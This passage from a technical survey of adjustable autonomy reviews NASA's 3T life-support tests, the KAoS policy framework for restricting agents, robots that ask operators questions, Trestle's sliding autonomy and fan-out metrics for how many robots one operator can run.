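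Manual commands still pass through the software, which doesn't overwrite them while manual control is active. Schreckenghost (1999) explains in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* that an operator in manual mode still gets warnings because the programs that monitor the equipment are separate from those that control it. An ordinary switch between "automatic" and "manual" often removes the warnings along with the automatic control, just when a person is most likely to make a mistake.

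### The 1997 chamber test

In autumn 1997, four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days. Wheat in a second chamber produced enough oxygen for one of them, and conventional equipment supplied the other three. 3T moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the chambers, an airlock and several tanks. It ran around the clock for 73 days, and its planner scheduled the wheat harvests and the burning of the crew's solid waste.

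In earlier tests, engineers spent at least 16 hours a day at the control console. Dorais and colleagues report that the gas-transfer system needed six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each burn and three for each harvest. With a burn every four days, these figures add up to 18 to 20 hours a week, most of it for burns and harvests. That is still over 80 percent less than the earlier 112 hours.

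Some of this work required little judgement. In *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues (2002) explain that the incinerator's software was shut down between burns, so someone had to start it and reconnect its data each time. Engineers also copied data logs by hand three times a week, took sensors out of service to calibrate them, and sometimes suspended one control strategy to try another. When nutrients leached away and wheat died, they planted more and adjusted the nutrients themselves. The software could also prompt them for laboratory results that no sensor provided.

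The system had to avoid injecting carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while people were inside, so the designers also included interlocks that suspended control altogether.

Someone was always on site during the test because other life-support equipment still needed people there, so the test did not show that engineers would leave such a system unattended.

### Running water recovery unattended

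*Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes tests of a plant with about 200 sensors and actuators that turned volunteers' urine and wash water into drinkable water. Microbes removed organic compounds and ammonia, and a reverse osmosis unit pushed the water through membranes. An evaporator recovered more water from the leftover brine, and a final unit removed remaining impurities.

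All four units were running together by January 2001. At first the manager of the water team required somebody to stay overnight and at weekends, but from February the software ran unattended. One control engineer at a time was on duty, checking the data from home or an office about every six hours and going to the laboratory if something needed fixing. For security reasons, nobody could send commands remotely.

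Bonasso and colleagues report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75 percent. The total is 282 days, which roughly matches the period from a restart in March 2001 to the end of the main test on 25 December. But the plant ran until April 2002, and Schreckenghost and colleagues give the same percentage for a full year. The reported average of six hours' downtime a month is also inconsistent with the total, since the remaining 84 hours average about nine a month over 282 days. The record is impressive by any of these figures, but it describes the control software more than the plant. Hardware failures halted the plant about 25 times.

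The record also mainly covers the two lower tiers. The units mostly reacted to the water they received, so they needed little central planning, and the test engineers did most of what the planner would have done.

One exception began as a request from the water team. Microbes slowly clogged eight long tubes, and staff had to clear them with bursts of air. They had to do this more and more often, eventually at night and at weekends, and whenever they forgot, a tube clogged. About halfway through the test, a biological engineer asked whether the top tier could take over the job. The control team wrote a scheduler that checked the tubes every hour, ranked them by pressure and time since their last cleaning, and had the sequencer clear one. Staff could still set the maximum pressure for each tube. By the end, the software was clearing a tube an hour, day and night, and people stepped in only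 when air wasn't enough.

### Failures after 11 p.m.

The microbes died if water stopped circulating for more than five or six hours. In spring 2000, while only two units were running, a failing power supply began to reset the control computers, which set the pump speeds to zero. When this happened after the last check of the evening, at about 11 p.m., staff found the colonies dead in the morning. Starting a new colony took two weeks.

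The water team assigned people to watch the controls around the clock. After more resets, it took both units off the software and ran them by hand. The control team replaced the power supply, but the water team still didn't trust the software and waited another two weeks before allowing it back. It kept the round-the-clock shifts for two more weeks, until the software detected a real pump failure.

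Another problem occurred about every six weeks, when a faulty data packet stopped the sequencer. Unread messages then piled up until the message server crashed about an hour later, causing the skills to crash too. The pumps kept running at their last settings. In one case, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the filter beds, which staff had to repack by hand. In another, the reverse osmosis unit sucked in air, which ruined its membranes.

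3T let a person replace one tier without stopping the others, but it had not been designed to handle the loss of a tier. The remedy was a timer in the program that managed each unit's skills. If the program received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, it put its unit into a protected state, for instance by turning off the evaporator's heaters. Packet failures did no further damage during the test.

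### Taking a unit out and putting it back

The procedures from the water test show how the software could give up control of a piece of equipment and later resume it. For example, a technician might have to replace a valve in the reverse osmosis unit twenty minutes into the phase that concentrates brine.

The technician stops the unit and marks it as unavailable on the display. The software could infer some of this from its sensors, because the valve reports its position. But the pumps that fed the microbe tubes gave no reading of their speed, because the project had chosen a cheaper model. A change in a pump showed up only in the pressure, three to five minutes later.

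When the reverse osmosis unit stops, the evaporator sends its stored water to the polishing unit. Once that water runs out, both units go into standby. Upstream, water backs up behind the reverse osmosis unit, so the pump feeding the microbe unit slows and eventually stops. Each unit responds to its own water level or pressure, so no planner needs to arrange these changes.

When the technician has finished, the sequencer has to resume from a state it did not create. It reads the log it updated every thirty seconds before the stop, which shows that the unit was twenty minutes into the phase. It checks each valve and turns only those in the wrong position, then makes sure the right pumps are on. It sets the phase timer to twenty minutes and continues. The engineers built this method for power cuts and equipment failures, but it works just as well if a person has moved the valves.

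Its weakness is that the software measures the valve positions but relies on a stored value for the twenty minutes. If the technician drained the pipes during the repair, the brine implied by the timer would be gone, but the valve positions would still match what the software expected. It would detect the error only if another sensor happened to respond.

The software also needs a signal that the person has finished. Staff sometimes purged the microbe tubes by hand, which lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. The engineers therefore added a "Purge By Staff" setting. With it on, low pressure still produced a warning, but the software took no action. A timer cancelled the setting after twenty minutes.

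In the notation of Scerri and colleagues, this is H(20)A. The 20-minute limit prevents a forgotten setting from disabling the shutdown permanently, but it is fixed regardless of how long the work takes. The shutdown may interrupt a purge that takes 25 minutes, while after a 5-minute purge the unit has only a warning to protect it from a real loss of pressure for another 15 minutes.

### Reaching people who are elsewhere

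Once the engineers stopped sitting at the console, they had to interrupt other work to check on the plant, and they told one another about manual changes by phone and email. The software could send an email when it cleared a tube, but it sent no notice of most events.

Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues (2002), in *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, proposed giving each person a software assistant, modeled partly on Electric Elves. The assistant would decide whether an event mattered to its user's current role, and whether to send an email or sound an alarm. Users could set preferences, but could not use them to suppress notices their role required. The assistants would also resolve conflicts between different people's commands. A person's authority to give a command would depend on how much of the plant the command affected.

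The assistants would also track whether manual work was complete, which could replace a fixed timer. They would have direct evidence of work done through a computer, but would have to infer whether other work was complete from the person's location and planned tasks. This evidence is weaker because a technician who leaves the room may have finished the job or may have gone to get a tool. The team built a prototype that could send notices, track tasks and locate people, but had not yet implemented many of the rules it had designed for sharing command.

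### Slow processes

A valve in the water plant took three or four seconds to turn, and the evaporator's heaters took about five minutes to warm the air. The sequencer therefore had time to check everything before it resumed control, and a unit could usually go five minutes without a signal from the sequencer. Such delays would not be acceptable for a robot arm that is holding a load when its operator gives up control.

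The slow pace also made tuning and diagnosis harder. The team needed a week and a half of experiments to find out how often to clean the reverse osmosis membranes. Equipment wore out over months, and for about the first six months the engineers struggled to tell software faults from hardware faults.

The tests also did not include the harder conditions of a Mars base. No crew depended on the water plant, and the engineers on call had built the software and could go to the laboratory in person. The tests therefore do not show how well an astronaut who had not used the controls for months would take over in an emergency.

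In 1998 Dorais and colleagues reported that work was under way to have 3T run eight life-support subsystems on a space station module due for launch in 2002. But Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost (2007) write in *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* that ground controllers still ran the station's life support mainly by following standard procedures. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues write in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that the usual reason for not using intelligent control software was that space programmes saw it as an unacceptable risk.

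*Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy*, by the Houston team's Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost (2006), describes a format for procedures that either a person or a computer can execute. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues (2008), uses such procedures to increase automation in small steps, so that flight controllers do not have to accept a fully autonomous system all at once.

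## Governing agents by outside rules: KAoS

The Houston engineers had written the control software they supervised, so they could change the code when the software shut down a unit that staff were purging. An organisation that runs agents from several suppliers often can't do that. It may not have the source code, and it may not know whether an agent contains serious mistakes or was built to do harm.

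KAoS is a set of services for limiting what agents do without knowing how they work inside. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Andrzej Uszok and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida developed it from the mid-1990s. KAoS checks the actions an agent attempts against *authority rules*, which people write and can change while the agent is running. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues call these rules policies in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (2003).

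Users of the Friday assistants could also prohibit actions, but Friday applied the prohibitions itself as it planned, so they were only as reliable as Friday's code. In KAoS, a separate program applies the rules.

### Four kinds of rule

An *authorization* permits or forbids an action. An *obligation* requires an action when some event triggers it, or waives such a requirement. For the calendar assistant, the four kinds might look like this:

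| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Positive authorization | The assistant may postpone meetings by up to 15 minutes |
| Negative authorization | The assistant may not change meetings with outsiders |
| Positive obligation | When a meeting moves, the assistant must tell everyone invited |
| Negative obligation | The assistant need not tell people who have already declined |

The rules and the descriptions of agents' actions have to use the same terms, or KAoS can't match them. It therefore has an *ontology*, a vocabulary that a computer can reason with. The 2003 version defined 79 classes of things, such as actions, people and places, and 41 properties to describe them. Developers added their own terms for each application. The team first wrote the vocabulary in DAML and later in its successor, the Web Ontology Language (OWL).

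The classes form a hierarchy. If the vocabulary defines postponing and cancelling as kinds of "changing a meeting", a rule against changing meetings covers both. It also covers any other kind of change a developer adds later, without being rewritten.

OWL could not express some ordinary rules, such as one that stops employees from using other departments' printers. That rule requires KAoS to compare two details of the same action, the employee's department and the printer's. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008), in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, describe a separate reasoning program that they added for such comparisons. With it, a user could let an assistant move only the meetings that the assistant's own user had organised.

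### From attempt to verdict

Suppose the assistant tries to postpone a 3 p.m. meeting with a client by ten minutes. The request first reaches an *enforcer*, a program between the assistant and the calendar. The enforcer holds the request and describes it in the shared vocabulary, giving the assistant's identity, the type of action, and details such as the invitees and the length of the delay. It then checks whether the rules authorise it.

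A *guard* receives the rules for one part of the computer system and gives the enforcer the information it needs to answer a request. KAoS finds and ranks every rule that fits the description of the requested action, and the highest-ranking authorization determines whether the action is allowed. If that authorization is a permission, KAoS also collects any obligations the action triggers, such as telling the people invited. If it is a prohibition, the enforcer blocks the request. The guard can report which rule was responsible, although in some secure systems it would have to withhold this.

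*KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) reports that the check takes less than a millisecond on average. Because the enforcers can store their rules locally, they keep working if they lose contact with the central directory, though they won't receive new rules until the connection returns.

How well KAoS can control an unknown agent depends on where the enforcer runs. Control is strongest when the enforcer is in the operating system or virtual machine that runs the agent, because it can then control any program, however it was written. An enforcer can also be part of the platform through which agents communicate. On one such platform, developers had to replace a single reference in their code to bring an agent under the rules. Agents without this change typically got very limited permissions, which gave developers a reason to make it.

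Obligations are harder to enforce because an enforcer can block an action but can't make an agent perform one. If an agent has to report its status every five minutes, a monitor can only detect a missing report and then try to fix the problem, reduce the agent's permissions or publish the failure for other agents to see. In 2003, KAoS could represent obligations but not enforce them. By 2008, it had monitors to enforce them and a component that could pass an obligation to somebody else.

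### Two rules that disagree

The first two rules in the table conflict over the client meeting, since one permits short postponements and the other forbids any change to a meeting with outsiders. They don't conflict over everything:

| Attempted action | Does the permission apply? | Does the prohibition apply? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone a staff meeting by 10 minutes | Yes | No | Allowed |
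| Postpone a client meeting by 10 minutes | Yes | Yes | The higher-ranking rule decides |
| Cancel a client meeting | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Postpone a staff meeting by 30 minutes | No | No | The default decides |

In 2003, KAoS ranked rules by a priority number and by how recently someone had updated them. If the user gives the prohibition a priority of 10 and the permission a priority of 5, the prohibition takes precedence and the assistant can't postpone the client meeting.

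KAoS detects the conflict when the user enters the second rule, before anyone tries to move a meeting. It then rewrites the losing rule, removing only the cases that the winning rule covers. The original rule allowed short postponements of all meetings. After KAoS removes meetings that involve outsiders, the rule becomes "the assistant may postpone staff meetings by up to 15 minutes".

Now suppose that both rules have the same number and the user entered the permission a day later. The permission wins because it is newer, and KAoS rewrites the prohibition as two narrower ones. The assistant may not postpone a client meeting by more than 15 minutes, and it may not change one in any other way. It can still postpone a client meeting by ten minutes, which is probably not what the user intended. KAoS shows her the rewritten rules so that she can notice this. It also keeps a link to the original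 prohibition and can restore it if she later deletes the permission.

KAoS uses the same method when one rule requires something that another forbids. Suppose the assistant must tell everyone when a meeting moves but may not email outsiders. If the ban has higher priority, KAoS narrows the obligation to telling the staff. This removes the conflict, but nobody tells the client about the move.

The 2008 version handles conflicts differently. If a new rule conflicts with an existing one of equal rank, KAoS rejects it and suggests how to resolve the conflict. If the ranks differ, KAoS accepts both rules and uses the ranking to decide each request.

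Uszok and colleagues had also found that people struggled to choose meaningful priority numbers and to keep track of how the numbers related to each other. They therefore began adding other ways to rank rules, including by author, age and scope, or by putting prohibitions ahead of permissions. Putting prohibitions ahead protects the client meeting whichever rule the user entered first. Ranking by author might not, since a permission from her director could outrank her own prohibition. Ranking by scope doesn't clearly favor either rule, because the prohibition covers fewer meetings than the permission but more kinds of change.

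### Defaults and missing details

No rule covers delaying a staff meeting by half an hour, so whether the assistant may do it depends on a default that an administrator sets for each *domain*, a group of people or agents under common rules. Uszok and colleagues call a domain tyrannical if it forbids everything that no rule permits, and laissez-faire if it permits everything that no rule forbids. In a laissez-faire domain, the assistant can postpone the meeting by half an hour. A user who writes "may postpone by up to 15 minutes" presumably intends a limit, but the rule permits those delays without forbidding longer ones.

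When a detail is missing, the 2003 version of KAoS assumes that the detail meets the condition of a prohibition but not of a permission. Suppose one person invited to a meeting has a private email address, and the calendar doesn't record whether she is an outsider. KAoS applies the rule that protects outsiders, and if that rule ranks higher, the assistant can't move the meeting.

This is a cautious assumption, but it only helps when a detail is missing. If the calendar wrongly lists the client as an employee, KAoS has a complete description of a permitted action and allows it. In 2008 Uszok and colleagues still listed uncertain information as a subject for future research.

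### Coalition exercises and a Navy pier

Military coalitions were an obvious use for KAoS because their members have to combine software that none of them fully controls. In the DARPA-sponsored Coalition Agents eXperiment (CoAX), KAoS managed the structure of a simulated coalition and the rules between its members. Another system, Nomads, limited the computing resources that untrusted agents could use.

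In a later demonstration that extended the CoAX scenario, a planning program has to find transport and a hospital for an airman downed in the Red Sea, near four fictional countries. Several helicopters and a patrol boat are available, but the coalition forbids its members to carry injured airmen in helicopters from one of the countries, Gao. When the planner asks a directory for rescue services, a KAoS enforcer intercepts the reply and removes the Gaoan helicopters. The coalition can therefore apply the rule without telling Gao that it exists, which would be difficult if the rule had to appear in the directory.

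KAoS also checked the planner's draft before anyone acted on it. It found an obligation to notify the coalition commander once the airman was safe, and added that step to the plan. Such advance checks aren't always conclusive. If a plan doesn't specify how long the assistant will postpone a meeting, KAoS may find that the action could be permissible, and the enforcer has to check again when the assistant tries to postpone it.

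The demonstration shows that KAoS could enforce a rule entered on screen by blocking an offer. It provides little evidence about real rescues, because the developers wrote both the rule and the situation it applied to. Uszok and colleagues report more demanding tests of speed and scale in a DARPA logistics programme. With more than a thousand agents and hundreds of rules, KAoS could check a change for conflicts and distribute it in a few seconds. Those tests support the claim that KAoS could handle a large organisation, but they don't measure how often people wrote the rules they needed or how much harm the rules prevented.

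The team also used KAoS with robots. In *Coordinated Operations in Mixed Teams of Humans and Robots* (2008), Johnson, Intlekofer and colleagues aimed to coordinate robots with very different capabilities in real time. They wanted people to be able to talk with the robots and gesture on a screen, as well as drive them by remote control. In one outdoor exercise, two people and five robots searched a Navy pier for an intruder and caught him. They had divided into smaller teams, which KAoS rules coordinated.

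That was a harder setting than a simulated coalition because the robots had to move around a real pier and communicate over an ordinary wireless network. But the 2008 account of KAoS describes the exercise in a single sentence and doesn't compare it with a search by the same team without KAoS, so it is unclear whether the rules helped the team find the intruder.

### Able, permitted and obliged

Bradshaw distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it is permitted or obliged to do. For example, an assistant with the password to a calendar might be able to cancel any meeting but be permitted only to postpone meetings, and be obliged to tell people when it postpones one.

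A person can therefore adjust an agent's autonomy in several ways. Taking away the password removes the agent's ability to act, while a new rule removes only its permission, so it could still act if an enforcer failed. Requiring the assistant to report every postponement lets the user catch mistakes sooner without reducing the number of meetings it can move. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale would represent all of these changes as movements along a single line.

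Permissions can also be slow to withdraw. In one version for shared computing networks, KAoS gave each approved program a temporary certificate that listed its permissions, and could not cancel it early. For example, if a certificate lasted an hour and an administrator changed the rule after ten minutes, the program could keep using its old permissions for another fifty minutes.

Fixed rules can be wrong in an emergency. If the Gaoan helicopter is the only one near the airman, the coalition's ban may do more harm than good, and the person with authority to lift it may be asleep. Bradshaw's group planned another component, Kaa, that would use decision theory to adjust permissions in such situations.

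Suppose, for illustration, that a decision loses 1 point for each minute in the water and 60 points for breaking the coalition's agreement. The Gaoan helicopter would arrive in 20 minutes and the alternative in 100. Keeping the ban loses 100 points and lifting it loses 80 (20 + 60), so a component that minimises the loss would lift it. If breaking the agreement loses more than 80 points, the component should keep the ban.

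The result depends on a number that nobody can measure. The coalition may also have imposed the ban so that nobody would weigh the matter again under pressure. If Kaa can lift the ban whenever the benefits seem large enough, the ban becomes one more penalty in a calculation, as in Friday's MDP. One possible safeguard is to let Kaa adjust only some rules. KAoS could express this limit because its vocabulary included actions such as approving a rule. In 2008, Uszok and colleagues still listed better probabilistic techniques for automatic adjustment as future work.

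Rules can also bring a person into a decision. The team built a system for the US Army to decide which sensitive documents a soldier could receive on a given mission. When the rules didn't allow a document to be released as it stood, they could help identify whether a person could approve the release or whether the system could alter the document to make it safe to send. This resembles a transfer of control, but it is triggered by a written rule instead of the agent's estimate of its own competence.

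### Harm from permitted actions

KAoS can only control actions that someone has described in its vocabulary and built an enforcer to intercept. The editing tool offers administrators only the actions that have enforcers, which prevents them from writing rules that nothing would enforce but also means they can't use the tool to forbid any other action. For example, unless an enforcer examines the content of emails, an assistant that may not postpone a client meeting could in effect do so by emailing the client that the user will be ten minutes late.

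A series of permitted actions can do harm too. Suppose a staff meeting runs from 2:00 to 2:45 and the user meets a client at 3:00. The assistant postpones the staff meeting by 15 minutes, and later by another 15. The rules permit both changes, and neither moves the client meeting. But the staff meeting now ends at 3:15, so the user will have to leave it early or keep the client waiting.

In 2003 Uszok and colleagues acknowledged that KAoS could not yet reason adequately about actions made up of smaller ones. By 2008 a rule could refer to past events, such as by refusing access to anyone with two or more failed logins in the last five days. A user could similarly forbid postponing the same meeting twice in one day. That would keep the staff meeting from overlapping with the client's, but it would also block a second delay on an afternoon when the user was otherwise free. If the rule counted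 each assistant's actions separately, a colleague's assistant could still postpone the meeting a second time.

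## Robots that ask and teams that share control

A rule can forbid a robot to enter a passage, but deciding whether the robot would fit takes judgement, which a person looking at the robot's camera image can often provide. In the late 1990s Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, began building a remotely driven vehicle that could ask for this kind of help. They presented it at the 1999 symposium on adjustable autonomy.

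In conventional remote driving, the operator gives orders, and a robot that gets stuck has no way to request advice. In *Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) propose that the robot treat the operator as an "imprecise, limited source of information, planning and capability", much like one of its own noisy components. The operator still gives commands, but the robot sends questions as it works and uses the answers to make up for what it can't perceive or work out. It also has a model of its user, so it can adjust the dialogue and its level of autonomy to suit a novice or an expert.

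### Three questions in a narrow passage

Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, tried the system on eight volunteers unfamiliar with it. In sessions of about an hour, each person used a handheld computer to drive a small wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory. The researchers used a questionnaire to class the volunteers as novices or experts and configured the system to match. Novices explored the room, while experts first had to get the robot through a narrow doorway. To provoke questions, the researchers fed the robot false sensor readings or secretly stalled its motors.

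One volunteer, whom the researchers call Picard, was steering the robot through a narrow passage when the simulated temperature rose. The robot stopped and asked what the safety limit should be, giving 23°C as the current figure. Picard answered 25. The robot then asked whether it could drive through, and he said no. It reported that the surroundings were very cluttered and asked for a maximum speed. The setting was 38 centimetres a second, and the robot recommended less than 37. Picard complained that the messages were annoying and began to ignore them, until a safeguard stopped the robot and it would not move without a reply.

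The third question was hardly worth asking, because the recommended change in speed was about one centimetre a second. Horvitz's LookOut weighed the value of a question against the nuisance of asking it, but the robot's software had only a simple filter that took no account of earlier questions.

Answering also took some effort, because the user had to stop driving to tap a blinking indicator on the handheld, read the question, and enter a reply. Some volunteers put this off for long periods in difficult spots, while others stopped immediately whenever a question appeared.

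Many questions could not delay the work. The robot withdrew some of them after a time limit. One volunteer missed several this way and said afterwards that she would have answered at once if she had noticed the indicator. But the safeguards for battery power, temperature and stalled motors could keep the robot stopped until the user replied. The first version of Friday also waited indefinitely, but waiting does less harm with a robot, because a stationary robot is usually safe and its operator is already holding the controls.

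### What the volunteers did with the questions

The power safeguard irritated users the most. Battery voltage dips during sharp turns, so the robot could stop and ask about low power, get an answer, and ask again a moment later. One user compared the messages to spam and said he assumed a blinking indicator was the same question again.

The temperature question, which the robot asked to protect itself, produced a more worrying reaction. Two volunteers set the limit as high as they could, and one of them said she did so to stop the robot from bothering her again. The question had given her a reason to weaken the robot's protection. Another volunteer raised the limit only slightly and expected the robot to ask again.

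Some volunteers also misunderstood the rules of the dialogue. One assumed that a new command would cancel old questions, so he didn't understand why the robot wouldn't obey him. It seemed to him that the robot was deciding how to use him. Another found "Can I drive through?" hard to answer because the attached camera image didn't show which gap the question referred to.

Fong and colleagues conclude that the questions especially helped novices understand the robot's problems, and that experts liked them less because they tired of answering. All eight participants drove well by the end of the session. But nobody drove the robot without the questions for comparison, and the researchers measured neither speed nor workload. They used interviews and observation to see how people's habits developed, and they list a controlled comparison with ordinary remote driving as future work. The study therefore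 provides good evidence about how asking can go wrong, but much weaker evidence that it improves driving.

### Trestle

The Trestle project at Carnegie Mellon took up a harder version of the problem, with three robots and one operator. Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006) point out in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* that in Fong's system the robot always performs the task and the person only supplies information. In Trestle, the person could take over all or part of a task. The researchers call this *sliding autonomy*, which means the same thing as adjustable autonomy, because they thought "adjustable" suggested a level fixed before the work began.

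The robots had to build a square from four beams and four connectors, as a stand-in for assembling solar power arrays in orbit. The connectors stood on casters to roughly imitate weightlessness, so they rolled away if pushed. A crane held each connector still while a mobile robot with an arm inserted the beam. A third robot, the Roving Eye, carried the cameras that the other two relied on.

The software divided most tasks into an *action* part and a *monitoring* part, and a person could take either. When inserting a beam, the robots did the action well but sometimes couldn't detect that they had finished, because the final gap was about as small as the error in the camera measurements. An operator watching the video could often tell. When the Roving Eye lost sight of one of the bar codes that marked each part, a person could take over the search, because they could guess where to look while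 the software could only sweep the camera over a grid. The software still determined when the search was over, because people couldn't easily see when it had recognised a bar code.

### Who would finish sooner

Before each attempt at a subtask, Trestle's software estimated how long the subtask would take if the robots made the next attempt and how long it would take if the operator did, and it gave the attempt to whichever had the shorter estimate. Friday, by contrast, weighed decision quality against the harm caused by waiting.

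For an attempt by the robots, the estimate is

E(robots) = P × *s* + (1 − P) × (*f* + E(next))

where P is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *s* is the average time of a successful attempt, and *f* is the average time of a failed one. E(next) is the expected time for whatever remains after a failure, when the software again picks the better of the two parties. The operator's estimate has the same form. All the numbers come from records of earlier attempts, sorted by how many failures came before, because one failure made another more likely.

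As an illustration, suppose the robots insert a beam at the first attempt 80 percent of the time, and at each later attempt 40 percent of the time. A success takes 60 seconds and a failure 120. The operator always succeeds, in *h* seconds. If the robots try first and the operator takes over after a failure, the expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (120 + *h*), or 72 + 0.2*h*. This is less than *h* whenever the operator needs more than 90 seconds. After one failure, another attempt by the robots has an expected time of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (120 + *h*), or 96 + 0.6*h*, which is less than *h* only if the operator needs more than 240 seconds. The best arrangement therefore depends on the operator:

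| Operator's time | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Under 90 seconds | Gives the operator the task at once |
| 90 to 240 seconds | Lets the robots try once, then asks for help |
| Over 240 seconds | Leaves the robots to keep trying |

A fixed rule such as "try twice, then ask" would suit only some operators. Since novices improve with practice, the software predicted how long a novice would take on the next attempt by fitting a logarithmic curve to the times of earlier attempts. After about 15 to 20 attempts at a task, when the improvement had levelled off, it used the operator's average time.

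Trestle's software also limited how long either party could hold a subtask. If an attempt ran well past the usual time, the software counted it as a failure and reconsidered who should continue. Sellner and colleagues found that operators rarely, if ever, gave up control voluntarily, so this limit was the main way for the robots to get a task back. Friday had used its timer to handle users who didn't answer.

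The estimates had a flaw that favoured whoever took over late. If the robots failed just before the end of a subtask and the operator finished it in ten seconds, the software recorded a ten-second success for the operator. Operators also had no effective way to refuse a subtask. If they handed it back, the software repeated the calculation, usually reached the same result, and immediately returned it to them.

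### Four ways of working

Sellner and colleagues compared full autonomy and *teleoperation*, in which the operator controlled everything remotely, with two forms of sliding autonomy. In the system-initiative form, only the robots could start a transfer. The operator worked on something else with the screen switched off until a sound signalled a request. In the mixed-initiative form, the operator watched throughout and could also step in unasked.

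The researchers had hoped to recruit outsiders, but after 14 hours of training, novices were still three times slower than experts, so they used two members of the project instead. Each built one side of the square 12 times by teleoperation, 16 times in the system-initiative form and 20 times in the mixed-initiative form. Another 24 runs were fully autonomous.

| Mode | Who could start a transfer | Time for one side | Success rate | Operator's workload |
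|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Nobody | About 438 seconds | 75% | None |
| System-initiative | The robots | Between 437 and 492 seconds | Higher for one operator, no higher for the other | Usually well below teleoperation, but high for one operator |
| Mixed-initiative | Either side | Between 437 and 492 seconds | Higher than full autonomy | About half that of teleoperation |
| Teleoperation | The operator had control throughout | 729 to 911 seconds | 96% on average | Highest |

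The workload figures come from NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate matters such as mental demand, effort and frustration.

As an illustration, if the four sides of a square succeed or fail independently, a 75 percent success rate per side means the robots alone would complete a whole square about 32 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for a teleoperator. The published times leave out failed runs, which favors the mode that failed most. In a similarly illustrative calculation, if every failure took as long as a success and the team could start again, full autonomy would need about 584 seconds for each finished side, and teleoperation at least 759. Autonomy would still be faster on average if failures did no lasting damage, but in orbit a connector that drifts away may be lost.

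The difference in reliability is based on only seven failures, six in 24 autonomous runs and one in 24 teleoperated runs. If the two modes were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. The evidence for the difference in speed is much stronger.

One operator was slightly slower on average when free to step in at will (the mixed-initiative form) than when only answering the robots' requests (the system-initiative form). Sellner and colleagues suggest that an eager operator took over tasks the robots would have finished sooner, though the difference was small enough to be chance. In the system-initiative form, the same operator did no better than the robots alone. That form can only help with failures the robots detect, so it would not have helped with Remote Agent's deadlock, which people on the ground had to notice. Sellner and colleagues recommend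 the mixed-initiative form in every case if robots miss most of their own errors.

One of the two operators reported a low workload when on call, while the other found this system-initiative form frustrating. A skilled operator may get so many requests that there is no time for other work, because the software compares only completion times and assigns no value to the operator's other work. *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, a later overview by the same group (Simmons, Singh and colleagues), reports that operators who only answered requests had a much lower workload than those who watched constantly. The second operator's results don't support so general a claim.

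### Giving the task back

While the operator controlled one robot, the others continued to monitor its progress. For example, if the operator moved the crane to brace a connector, the Roving Eye detected when the crane was in place. The mobile robot then approached with the beam, without needing an announcement from the operator.

This worked only if the operator did the expected task and nothing else. An operator who also undid an earlier step or started on the next side left the robots in a state their plan didn't cover. The Houston water plant's software had a similar weakness when it relied on a stored timer after manual repairs. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might also give up halfway, or finish the task in a way that broke one of the software's assumptions. At that stage the robots could retry a task but not replan, and the researchers left the problem for later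 work.

### How many robots one person can run

The Trestle group imagined a few people on Earth overseeing many teams of robots. Other researchers were looking for a way to estimate how many robots one person could handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it works acceptably while its operator ignores it. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. The number of robots one operator can run at once is the *fan-out*:

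fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. It needs the operator for 20 of every 80 seconds, or a quarter of the time, so one operator can run four such robots. Dividing 60 by 20 gives the three robots working unattended, and adding 1 counts the robot the operator is attending to.

The extra 1 assumes that a robot keeps working while it has the operator's attention. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) start from a more general formula that divides *activity time*, the time a robot is usefully active after a command, by interaction time. A car moves almost all the time its driver is steering it, and its neglect time is close to zero, so its fan-out is one. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for months, so the 1 drops out of the formula. If the robots with the 60 and 20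 seconds above also stopped working during interaction, the operator could look after four in rotation, but an average of only three would be working.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put simulated robots in random places with random goals and timed how long each one ran before it arrived or got stuck. These measurements were consistently too high. Videotapes of people using the system showed some of the reasons. Users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, long before it stopped. They also gave robots shorter trips than necessary because they didn't trust them to get around small obstacles.

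More than twenty years later, *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) builds this difference into the formula by separating how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. It treats the first as only an upper limit. In its example, an operator who returns to each robot after 30 seconds, when the robot could manage alone for 60, can run two and a half robots rather than four. In the accompanying study, both of the common older formulas overestimated the fan-out.

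### When requests coincide

Even with a well-calibrated operator, four robots do the work of four only if they need help at different times. Robots that meet obstacles at random will sometimes need help at the same time, and all but one must wait. Trestle had this problem. Its software didn't check whether the operator was busy, so it could send several requests at once and then wait while the operator worked through them.

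A standard queueing calculation gives the size of the loss. This illustration assumes that neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions, and that a robot works while the operator attends to it but stops while it waits for the operator. The average neglect time is 60 seconds throughout.

| Robots | At work, 20-second interactions | Average wait | At work, 30-second interactions | Average wait |
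|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 5 s | 1.8 | 10 s |
| 4 | 3.2 | 21 s | 2.7 | 43 s |
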